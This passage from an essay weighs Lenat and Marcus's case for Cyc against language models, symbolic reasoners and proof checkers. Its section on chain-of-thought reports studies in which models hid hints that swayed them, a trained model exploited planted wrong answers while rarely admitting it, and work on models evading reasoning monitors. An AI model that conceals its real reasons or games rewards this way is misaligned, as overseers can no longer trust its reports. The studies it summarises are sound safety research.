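Liu also finds something close to a contradiction in the plan to have a language model translate English for Cyc. To put "The ink is in the pen" and "The sheep is in the pen" into CycL, a translator must decide which pen is a writing instrument and which is an enclosure. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both. The translator has to know that a sheep doesn't fit into a writing pen and that people don't usually store ink in a farmyard. Lenat had long used such examples to argue that understanding language takes common sense, and he had also denied that a neural network could acquire common sense from scratch. So if a language model can do the translating, it already has the common sense that Cyc was supposed to supply.

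Lenat's side would probably do best to concede the point about ability. The knowledge is in the model in some form, but nobody can look it up, see where it came from or correct a single item of it.

Wolfram holds a similar view. He suspects that language models could now generate a great many of the statements that Cycorp's staff typed in. He also thinks the models learned logic much as Aristotle did, by finding patterns in what people say. He says their success suggests that common sense doesn't fundamentally need "deep 'structured logic'", though he concedes that a model may be far less efficient than a symbolic program, and perhaps less reliable. For serious computation, he wants models to call on other software.

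Lenat's favourite test of common sense was the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ by a word or so, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. In 2019 Lenat wrote to Wolfram offering to team up on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park". Cycorp does not appear to have published a score. That same year, language models with some extra training passed 90 per cent on the original set. On WinoGrande, a much larger and harder set, people score about 94 per cent, and OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Marcus and Davis, with other researchers, accepted that the models had beaten the test, but not that they had mastered common-sense reasoning.

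In 2023, Lenat and Marcus reported failures on individual questions, so there is no score to update. But other researchers have tested the same abilities on a larger scale.

ChatGPT's mistake about whether Putin believes that cats can breathe was a mistake about another person's mind. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave language models and 1,907 people the same psychological tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse than people at recognising faux pas.

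ChatGPT also answered wrongly when Lenat and Marcus asked whether a skateboard would run as well on wheels that weren't round. SimpleBench tests this kind of reasoning with trick questions about everyday objects and situations. People without special knowledge score about 84 per cent. The best model scored about 42 per cent when the test came out in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 per cent in November 2025.

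The answer that Romeo killed himself at the end of the play, but might or might not have died during it, contradicts itself. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such contradictions systematically. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X, and counted the pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

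Language models have also improved at harder reasoning. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Stronger models have followed in 2026.

None of this shows whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model answers 99 per cent of medical questions correctly. If 10,000 patients each ask one question, about 100 will get a wrong answer that reads just like the others. Auditing an answer means examining the grounds for it, which the overall score doesn't show. In his last email to Wolfram, in January 2023, Lenat worried that the models "train on CONVINCINGNESS rather than CORRECTNESS". Better models don't remove this worry, because people are likely to check less as errors become rarer.

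Critics can reply with Lenat and Marcus's own example that people trust a calculator without any explanation because they know what it is good for. But a language model takes on almost any task, and its few errors are harder to predict. Still, a language model's measured error rate is useful, and Cyc has none to compare with it.

### The reasons a model writes down

The critics can point to more than scores, since language models now produce something that looks like a trace. This is the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each fragment the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as working memory, much as a person does long division on paper. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains by rewarding the models when the final answer is right.

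A written argument can sometimes be checked regardless of what produced it. The graders at the Mathematical Olympiad did not need to know what happened inside the models, because they could judge whether a proof was valid by reading it. Software can also check some proofs if they are written in a formal language. Outside mathematics, a plausible argument for a drug or a loan decision can leave out the consideration that settled the matter, and a reader has no way to notice, so it matters whether the chain of reasoning is a faithful explanation.

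In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself in what looked like the file's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably swayed it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

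In another part of the study, the researchers trained a model in six set-ups that rewarded it for choosing a planted wrong answer. The model learned to exploit this on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the set-ups, it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought, and it often justified the wrong answer instead. Lenat and Marcus's argument predicts this failure. A premise that Cyc used to reach an answer can't go missing from its trace in this way.

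The experiment is a harsh test of chains of thought in one respect, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out and so has no need to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the hints complicated enough that the models had to reason through them, and the models then wrote that reasoning out visibly. The low rate of unfaithfulness that Arcuschin and colleagues found in the better models points the same way, though it covers only one kind of unfaithfulness.

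Korbak and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 researchers from several companies and institutes, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chance to read a model's reasoning is valuable but fragile. It is valuable because a model needs the text to think with on hard tasks. But further training that rewards only results could push the written reasoning towards shorthand that people can't follow. Training a model to write nicer-looking reasoning could teach it to hide things, and new designs might reason without words. The group urged developers to measure monitorability, roughly how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what the model is up to, and to publish the results.

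In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This is one company's measurement of one model, but it weakens the assumption that models will become easier to check as they become more capable. Ordinary users also see less than researchers do, because several companies show them only a summary of the model's chain of thought.

### Cited sources

Chatbots that search the web also offer a kind of provenance. A search program fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that links to them. This improves on the physician's invented journal article because a reader can open the link. But the link may lead nowhere useful, or the page may not support the sentence that cites it.

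In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could identify the sources of news passages. It gave each tool passages from 200 articles and asked for the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. The answers seldom indicated any uncertainty.

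In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers.

Medicine is closer to what Lenat and Marcus had in mind. In *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources that models cited for medical answers supported each statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

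These figures are all for 2025, and the products have changed since. A failed citation can still help, because a reader who opens the page can discover the problem, as the physician did with ChatGPT. But the reader has to do that for every statement. When Cyc's programs use an assertion, they record its source, so the link to the source doesn't depend on a model's choice of words. The assertion may still misstate its source, and an outsider may not understand it.

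### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine the model's computation directly instead of relying on its account of itself. This is difficult because the computation consists of enormous numbers of multiplications, none of which stands for anything recognisable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using "features", components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

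When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active inside the model and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This confirmed that the model was taking two steps, from city to state and from state to capital, and not just recalling that Dallas goes with Austin. The result comes close to a trace of the model's reasoning.

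The same method revealed an unfaithful explanation by the model. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel, one estimating the approximate sum and the other computing the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Anthropic said that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to interpret a prompt of a few dozen words. That is far too slow for checking a chatbot's answers as they come. The method also doesn't show which texts a model learned something from. The researchers could show that the model had connected Dallas with Texas, but not where it had learned the connection.

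## The case for joining language models to smaller logic systems

Some researchers accept that language models need an explicit logic system alongside them but do not think it has to be Cyc. Cyc is closed to outsiders, took forty years to build and relies on more than 1,100 specialised modules. The alternatives are much smaller, many are open, and some already run with language models. But each covers only a small part of what people know, and a defender of Cyc would say this is why they were quick to build.

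### A reasoner that works back from the question

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, checked s(CASP) against Lenat and Marcus's list point by point. s(CASP) is an open-source program that two of the group, Joaquín Arias and Gopal Gupta, helped to create. The group claims that it supports all 16 requirements and two that they add, which are spotting inconsistencies (such as a person who is both sitting and standing) and keeping several possible worlds apart.

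s(CASP) belongs to answer set programming, a family of logic languages that suit rules with exceptions. A program is a list of facts and rules:

```
bird(tweety).
bird(pengu).
penguin(pengu).

flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X can stand for any individual. So X flies if X is a bird and there is no proof that X is abnormal (`ab`), and every penguin is abnormal. Suppose a user asks whether Tweety flies. s(CASP) starts from the question and works backwards:

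1. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question and finds the one about flying. That rule has two conditions: Tweety must be a bird, and there must be no proof that Tweety is abnormal.
2. The first condition is in the list of facts.
3. For the second, it tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal. The only route is to show that Tweety is a penguin, and no fact or rule leads there, so the attempt fails and the condition holds.
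4. Both conditions hold, so the answer is yes.

The record of these steps is the justification, which s(CASP) can print in English or as a browsable web page. If the question is about Pengu, the attempt in step 3 succeeds, so the answer is no and the user gets a proof that Pengu does not fly because he is a penguin.

If someone later adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the answer changes without anyone rewriting a rule. A weakness of step 3 is that it treats a missing fact as false. If Tweety is a penguin but nobody recorded it, the answer is wrong and the justification still looks complete. For cases where this matters, the language has a stricter negation, written with a minus sign, that requires proof that a statement is false. For example, the rule `-flies(X) :- penguin(X)` means that penguins do not fly.

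Most answer set solvers first replace each variable with every individual it could stand for, then compute whole sets of consistent conclusions. The work grows very quickly with the number of individuals. s(CASP) skips the replacement step and returns only the conclusions that bear on the question, which also keeps the justification short.

The same search handles several other items on the list. For inference to the best explanation, the programmer marks a statement that may be assumed, and s(CASP) tries the case where it holds and the case where it doesn't. Tudor and colleagues handle contexts in a similar way. For example, Nemo is a fish, fish are animals, and animals other than humans can't talk. But Nemo is also a cartoon character, and human-like cartoon characters can talk. s(CASP) keeps two worlds, one where Nemo talks and one where he doesn't.

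### Working systems and worked examples

Tudor and colleagues report no new experiment. For some requirements they point to systems that they or others have built, and for the rest they show how a programmer could express the requirement in s(CASP).

| Requirement | What Tudor and colleagues offer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Justifications, as in a 2016 adviser for doctors treating chronic heart failure | Built system |
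| Induction | Algorithms that learn rules with exceptions from data | Built system |
| Speed | A planner for tasks in a simulated house, often under a second per question | Built system |
| Language | Chatbots in which a language model translates to and from logic | Built system, mostly for set tasks |
| Explicit ethics | Constraints in models of a painkiller pump and of administrative procedures | Built system, but the constraints are rules of one trade |
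| Analogy | A chatbot that moves from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio is in both | Built system, which they rate as partial |
| Modal phrases | An encoding of a puzzle about what a housing community's residents ought to do | Worked example |
| Arguments for and against | Several worlds, each listing what must be true to support it | Argument |
| Knowing one's limits | A record of which conclusions rest on an assumption | Feature without an application |

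The best evidence from practice comes from medicine. Forsante, a Finnish company, has used s(CASP) in a guide to administering the antipsychotic drug clozapine, and the guide is certified under the European Union's medical device rules.

The scorecard that compares s(CASP) with Cyc is less reliable. Tudor and colleagues filled it in themselves, without access to Cyc, and gave s(CASP) full marks on everything except analogy. They fail Cyc on fluency with quantifiers, which they take to mean reasoning when information is missing. Lenat and Marcus meant distinctions such as every Swede having the same king but not the same mother, which CycL can express. Tudor and colleagues also fail Cyc on broad and deep knowledge and pass s(CASP), yet they conclude that s(CASP) still needs a large foundation of common sense "like Cyc already possesses" and needs to run faster. They pass s(CASP) for the ways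 it could acquire knowledge, from data, simulators or language models, rather than for knowledge it already has.

At present, s(CASP) provides a reasoner, and someone must add the knowledge for each job. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that programmers often keep logic programs small and within one domain for speed, and that such programs then lack context they need. Lenat and Marcus's complaint about "baby-talk" also raises doubts about how much the language can express, which Tudor and colleagues answer only in part. Their housing puzzle shows that s(CASP) can represent obligations, but they do not work through a sentence about what one government believes another wants.

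### Translating a problem for a solver

A language model can also hand a problem to a solver, a program that derives or checks conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules. Take the sentences "All of Mary's children like football" and "Tom is Mary's child", and the question whether Tom likes football. The language model writes them in logic:

```
∀x (child(x, Mary) ⇒ likes(x, football))
child(Tom, Mary)
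Question: likes(Tom, football)
```

The solver then tries to prove both the last line and its negation. The answer is "true" if the line follows from the others, "false" if its negation does, and "unknown" if neither does. The language model does no reasoning after the translation, so every step from premises to answer can be inspected.

*Safe* (2025), a paper on checking mathematical reasoning step by step, cites two 2023 systems, Logic-LM and LINC, as prominent examples of this approach. Logic-LM returns the solver's error messages to the language model so that it can repair faulty formulas. On five sets of logic puzzles, it scored on average about 18 per cent higher than the same models did with chain-of-thought prompting. LINC has the language model translate each problem into logic several times and takes the solver's most common answer. With GPT-4, it beat chain-of-thought prompting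 by 26 percentage points on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles generated by a program from simple rules. On FOLIO, a set written by people, it did about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. Some of LINC's failures there came from facts that the sentences left unstated because any reader would supply them, which is the kind of knowledge that Lenat's staff spent decades writing down.

These margins were measured against 2023 models. Reasoning models now solve many such puzzles without a solver, so adding one improves scores less than it did then, but it still provides a derivation that a person can follow.

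Later systems give the language model more chances to correct itself. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' actions before they happen, lists several. Sequent-Prover (2026) trains agents to write programs for a solver and revise them using its feedback. VERGE (2026) uses logical checks to find which part of an answer is wrong, and the language model then rewrites the answer.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 (2025) had some of the best results of that year in a narrow field. A language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program derives what follows from them. It solved 84 per cent of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024. Its formal language covered only 88 per cent of them, up from 66 per cent in the first version, so most of its failures were on problems it could not express.

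Logic puzzles and olympiad problems come with all the premises needed to answer them, but for everyday questions somebody has to supply the premises and the vocabulary. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) list the need to define predicates and rules for each task among the reasons rule-based AI lost ground to neural networks. They compared three general toolkits for building hybrids of the two, using the addition of two handwritten digits as the task throughout. A neural network recognises the digits, and the symbolic part needs only definitions of a digit and a sum.

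Zeng and colleagues used this design for an everyday task, recommending restaurants. A language model turns what the customer types into predicates about food, budget and whether children are coming. Rules in s(CASP) specify what information the chatbot needs before it can recommend a place, so it asks for whatever is missing, then makes a recommendation and explains it. When the customer changes the subject, the language model labels the remark irrelevant and the chatbot steers the conversation back to restaurants.

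A defender of Cyc would say that label covers most of human knowledge. Supporters of small systems could reply that a restaurant adviser doesn't need all that knowledge, and that a company could build another small program for the next task. That works as long as the tasks are known in advance. Users of a general chatbot ask questions that nobody has prepared for, and Lenat and Marcus wrote with those questions in mind.

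### Checking answers against a company's rules

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a logic checker for company chatbots under the name Automated Reasoning checks. The chatbot writes its answers in the usual way, and the checker compares them with rules that the company has written down. AWS describes the procedure in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*:

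1. The company uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, such as its leave policy or its conditions for a mortgage.
2. A language model extracts a list of variables and a set of logical rules. A report scores how well these match the document and links each one to the statements it came from.
3. The company's staff review the rules, try them on sample questions and save a fixed version.
4. When the chatbot answers someone, a language model translates the question and the answer into values for the variables.
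5. A solver works out whether those values agree with the rules, and returns a finding that cites the rules it used.

*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance, describes rules written as formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers.

Suppose a company grants parental leave only to people who work full time and have served at least 12 months. The formal rule would be:

```
qualifies ⇔ (full_time ∧ months_served ≥ 12)
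```

An employee who has worked full time for eight months asks about leave, and the chatbot tells her that she qualifies. The translation sets `full_time` to true, `months_served` to 8 and `qualifies` to true. These values cannot all hold under the rule, so the solver proves that the answer contradicts the policy. If another employee mentions only that he has been there for three years, the answer "yes" is consistent with the rule but depends on his working full time. The checker reports that as an unstated assumption, and the chatbot can ask him about it. The product only returns findings, so the company's own software must block the answer, rewrite it or let it through.

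AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the claim of up to 99 per cent accuracy in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. This is the vendor's own best-case figure, and it concerns the detection of correct responses. A checker that approved everything would detect every correct response, so buyers also need to know how many wrong answers Amazon's checker approves. An outside test would have to count both wrong answers approved and correct answers rejected, on policies that Amazon had not chosen. A week after repeating the claim, AWS told customers in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well they define the policy.

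The domain has to be very narrow. AWS advises customers to give each policy a single subject, such as human resources or finance. The checks work only in American English, and the solver can fail on exponents and irrational numbers. Above all, the checker ignores any statement that the policy has no variable for. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The checker might approve this if the policy covers doctors' notes but has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

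Anyone reading that sentence knows that a fake note doesn't count as an excuse, although the school's policy probably has no rule about fake notes. Cyc's ontologists looked for this sort of gap, so Cyc's supporters could fairly cite the example in its favor. Adding a variable for fake notes would fix this case, but a genuine note about somebody else, or one from three years ago, would need another variable. Rule checkers work better for policies whose writers tried to leave nothing to common sense, which is roughly true of mortgage conditions and insurance terms.

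### Checking every step of a proof

Proof assistants apply the strictest form of checking. Lean, the one that AI developers mostly use, is a programming language in which a user writes a mathematical claim and then a proof of it:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the claim that, for any natural numbers *a* and *b*, *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The part after it is the proof, which here cites a result already in Lean's library. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that the proof establishes the claim and rejects the proof if any step fails. A language model can therefore guess at proofs any number of times, because the kernel accepts only valid ones.

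*Position* (2026) argues for keeping symbolic checkers, against the view that a good enough language model could also do the checking. A neural judge accepts some false proofs, so its approval makes a proof only probably correct, whereas the kernel's approval does not depend on how the proof was produced. The paper credits the kernel for the result of a 2025 system that proved 95.08 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal language.

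OpenAI has since applied Lean to research mathematics. In August 2026 it released ten results on open problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a language model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

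On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, the Argentine news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain errors.

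OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two used its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was most worried about those without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

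A kernel catches slips such as a wrong sign, so the episode favours formal proof. It also shows that much of even a well-funded company's mathematics still has no formal proof. However, a Lean proof gives less assurance than it seems to if people read the paper instead of the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thought that the Lean code contained a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

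Lean can express nearly all of modern mathematics, so the charge of baby-talk does not fit it. Its domain is narrow because a user must define every term exactly and prove every claim from stated premises. Mathematicians have spent years building a library of such definitions. Physicists have begun one, PhysLean, but no comparable library covers parents, horses or doctors' notes. Lean's logic also has no built-in support for rules that hold only by default. Once a theorem follows from some premises, no further fact can undo it, whereas Cyc can withdraw its conclusion about the smiling parent. A programmer could describe default reasoning inside Lean, but would have to rebuild much of what Cyc and s(CASP) already provide.

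Some developers are using Lean outside mathematics, in areas whose terms are already exact. *LEANGUARD* uses it to check each call that an AI agent proposes to make to another program. Applying a rule such as "never delete a file outside this folder" takes no common sense, because "file", "folder" and "delete" have precise meanings on a computer.

### An open successor to Cyc

After their 2025 workshop, Chaudhri and colleagues proposed an open knowledge resource that would be broader than any of these systems. Gupta, the co-creator of s(CASP), signed the proposal alongside the Cyc veterans, so it has supporters on both sides.

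Chaudhri and colleagues agree with Lenat about expressiveness. They consider knowledge graphs such as Wikidata and ConceptNet too awkward or too weak for general knowledge. In biology, for example, a drug may raise a gene's activity in one context and lower it in another, and much of what doctors rely on is not firmly established. The new resource would therefore need richer languages. Chaudhri and colleagues name s(CASP) and Lean among the candidates, so they do not dismiss every alternative to CycL as too simple.

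The proposal differs from Lenat's approach in how the work is organised. Cyc has one language, one company and one knowledge base, whereas the proposed resource would consist of separate modules that engineers could install as easily as other software. It would be patterned on Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Each module would serve a practical task, a non-profit foundation would run the resource, and anyone could use it under a permissive licence. People would set the direction and review formal statements that language models had drafted from documents. This is close to Lenat and Marcus's third proposal, but with more human checking than they hoped to need.

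Workshop participants also wanted better tests than Winograd schemas. Chaudhri and colleagues propose tests that examine the reasoning steps and the individual pieces of knowledge behind an answer, and they suggest that Cyc's knowledge base could help generate them.

Getting the modules to work together is the hardest part of the plan. Chaudhri and colleagues admit that there is no easy way to translate between formal languages, so knowledge written in one cannot readily be used in another. A hospital that installed a module on drugs in s(CASP) and one on staffing in some other language could not draw a conclusion from both until somebody had connected them. Two groups of volunteers might also formalise the same word in incompatible ways, since "contains" has different senses in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". Cyc avoids much of this because a trained staff controls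 its single language, common vocabulary and named contexts. A Cyc supporter could say that most of the work the workshop hopes to spread among volunteers is agreeing on such things.

It is also unclear who would volunteer. Chaudhri and colleagues report that universities advertise fewer posts in the field and fewer students choose it, and they worry that nobody will replace the teachers who retire. They propose a virtual institute as a first phase and say that much work remains before their vision becomes a research programme.

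## Whether people could understand and check Cyc

Lenat and Marcus's proposal depends on Cyc's record of its steps, which helps only if someone can read it. How hard that is depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor who doubts an answer may want to read one assertion or follow the whole argument behind the answer. An engineer about to add a rule needs to predict which of several competing arguments will prevail afterwards. A regulator might want to survey the whole knowledge base to learn what it covers and how much of it is wrong. Cyc does best on single assertions, and the evidence that people can understand and check it is weaker for larger tasks.

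### Reading a single assertion

CycL has very little grammar, so most of the difficulty lies in its conventions. Take "John gave Mary a book". The obvious way to write it is a relation called "give" with places for the giver, the receiver and the gift, but then there is nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library". Cyc's ontologists instead followed the philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the event as a thing with its own name. In simplified form:

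```
(#$isa         #$Event123 #$Event)
(#$Sender      #$Event123 #$John)
(#$Receiver    #$Event123 #$Mary)
(#$GivenObject #$Event123 #$Book134)
```

Anyone can add a line for the date without changing the other lines. Readers who know the convention can check each line in seconds, and others can use Cyc's English version instead.

Concept names are a subtler problem, because readers will take them as ordinary English words. Cyc's reasoning programs use only the other assertions about a concept, not the meaning of its English name. OpenCyc, the part of the knowledge base that Cycorp once gave away, described `#$Philosopher` as someone who habitually thinks about philosophical matters, and noted that many such people are not professionals. One microtheory classed philosophers by what they do and another by their occupation. An auditor who read "Anna is a philosopher" as a statement about Anna's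 job could therefore approve an assertion that means something else. To check an assertion properly, an auditor often has to look up the definitions of the concepts in it.

The English version can also lose CycL's distinction between assertions that hold by default and those that have no exceptions. "Birds fly" and "Dogs are mammals" look alike unless the template adds a word such as "usually" to the first.

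Even experts can misread CycL at a glance. When GPT-3 translated into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, Cycorp's staff at first thought the translation was nearly right, according to Lenat and Marcus. On a closer look, they saw that it had the date touching the object. This counts partly in CycL's favour, since a careful reader could find the mistake in the translation itself.

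No one seems to have published a test of how accurately outsiders read CycL or its English versions. *Obituary for Cyc* reports that academics found the system difficult to use, but that complaint covers much more than the notation.

### Following the argument behind one answer

For a simple question, a Cyc trace is short and clear. If someone asks whether Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada, the trace might contain an assertion that Manitoba is a Canadian province, a rule that every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada, and the resulting conclusion. It also lists the microtheory that holds each premise, so a reader knows where to correct it.

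The best evidence on harder questions comes from the pilot phase of Project Halo, which began in 2002. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. To test how far existing systems could go, Vulcan hired three teams: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by SRI International, a research institute in California. Each team had four months to translate 70 pages of a college-level chemistry textbook into its own formal language.

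Vulcan then locked the systems on its own servers and released an exam of 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) tests that American school students take for college credit. One question was about what sodium azide breaks down into when it inflates an air bag. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that nobody had added extra help. Three chemistry professors marked 168 questions and parts of questions, giving each up to one point for a correct answer and up to one for the explanation.

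| Part of the exam | Markable parts | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70 per cent, Cycorp slightly above 50 |
| Detailed answers, mostly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form questions, some needing common sense | 38 | SRI clearly ahead |
| Whole exam | 168 | SRI slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp |

Most of the professors gave each system more than 40 per cent for correctness. The organisers equated that with about a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, close to the human average of 2.82. They had deliberately set a test that they thought the systems might fail.

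The explanations did worse than the answers, and the professors found Cycorp's the hardest to understand. Cyc explained every answer it got right, and the professors rarely found a mistake in its explanations. But some ran to more than 16 pages. One comment was "calculations are correct but once again buried". One professor said that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

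Cyc's explanations were long because it can put any detail of its reasoning into English automatically. Cycorp's engineers spent their time on filters to remove what the reader didn't need, but these removed too little. When a calculation involved a lot of arithmetic, Cyc spelled out every step. SRI's engineers instead wrote a template for each important rule, choosing what to mention and in what order. For the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution, SRI's program explained that strong bases are strong electrolytes, that sodium hydroxide is a strong base, and that its ions therefore reach the maximum concentration. The professors preferred SRI's explanations, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

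A template can hide an error from an auditor by leaving out the step that contains it. Cyc's version left out very little, but the important chemistry was hard to find among the trivial steps. The concise explanations that Lenat and Marcus want would require something like SRI's judgement about what to show, applied separately for each reader. The organisers, who included staff from all three teams, wrote that Cycorp made substantial progress on its filters in later projects, but they gave no scores for it. The pilot is now more than twenty years old.

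The marking also differed slightly from auditing, because the professors already knew the right answers and judged whether an explanation would earn marks in an exam. Systems rarely gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, which suggests that explanations do help a qualified reader spot mistakes. A direct test would put false assertions into the knowledge base and count how often a chemist who didn't know the answer found them in the trace. There appears to be no published test of this kind for Cyc.

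The pilot also gave little evidence that general knowledge makes Cyc better at specialised work. Cycorp's knowledge base for the exam was about a hundred times larger than those of the other two teams, but the team could not show that the extra knowledge had helped. It did make Cyc slow: in a second run, after all the teams had improved their programs, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes, SRI's 30 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours.

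### Predicting which argument will win

An argument is easier to follow once it has been made than to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to add a rule about a drug to Cyc. Its staff can read the rule, but they also need to know which existing answers it will change, which depends on how the rule interacts with millions of others.

*Obituary for Cyc* retells a story from 2001 in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. An ontologist had entered the rule that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and Cyc had applied it to the statue as well as to the metal. Nobody had entered a rule that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Someone reading the bronze rule on its own would probably have approved it.

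Cyc's search for arguments adds further uncertainty. According to *Obituary for Cyc*, by 2007 the system consisted of 1,097 specialised reasoning modules called "workers", four "tacticians" that choose among them, and a "strategist" on top. The modules post partial results to a shared workspace, where other modules develop the ones they can. The details of how the system chooses what to run next are a trade secret. Liu found only two brief descriptions, and neither would allow an outsider to predict which module will act on a given problem.

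Users can also change how Cyc searches. It has more than 150 settings, including the time limit, the number of answers wanted and how many steps to work back from the question. In 2007 Cycorp found that six combinations of settings could handle almost all of its test queries, so users could choose one of those instead of adjusting each setting. That is much easier, but users still can't see what a different choice would have found.

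This matters because Cyc ranks only the arguments it has found. In the example of Fred's language, if Cyc ran out of time before finding the more specific argument from Vitoria, it would answer "Spanish". The trace would be accurate and all its premises true, but a reader couldn't tell from it that a better argument existed.

Even Cyc's builders could be wrong about how their system worked. In a footnote that begins "Something we don't often talk about", Lenat disclosed that the general theorem prover, Cyc's supposed last resort, had timed out a million times in a row. When his team looked further back, they found it had been timing out for decades. They "quietly" turned it off, in 2010 according to Liu and about 2013 according to the footnote. Lenat said the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

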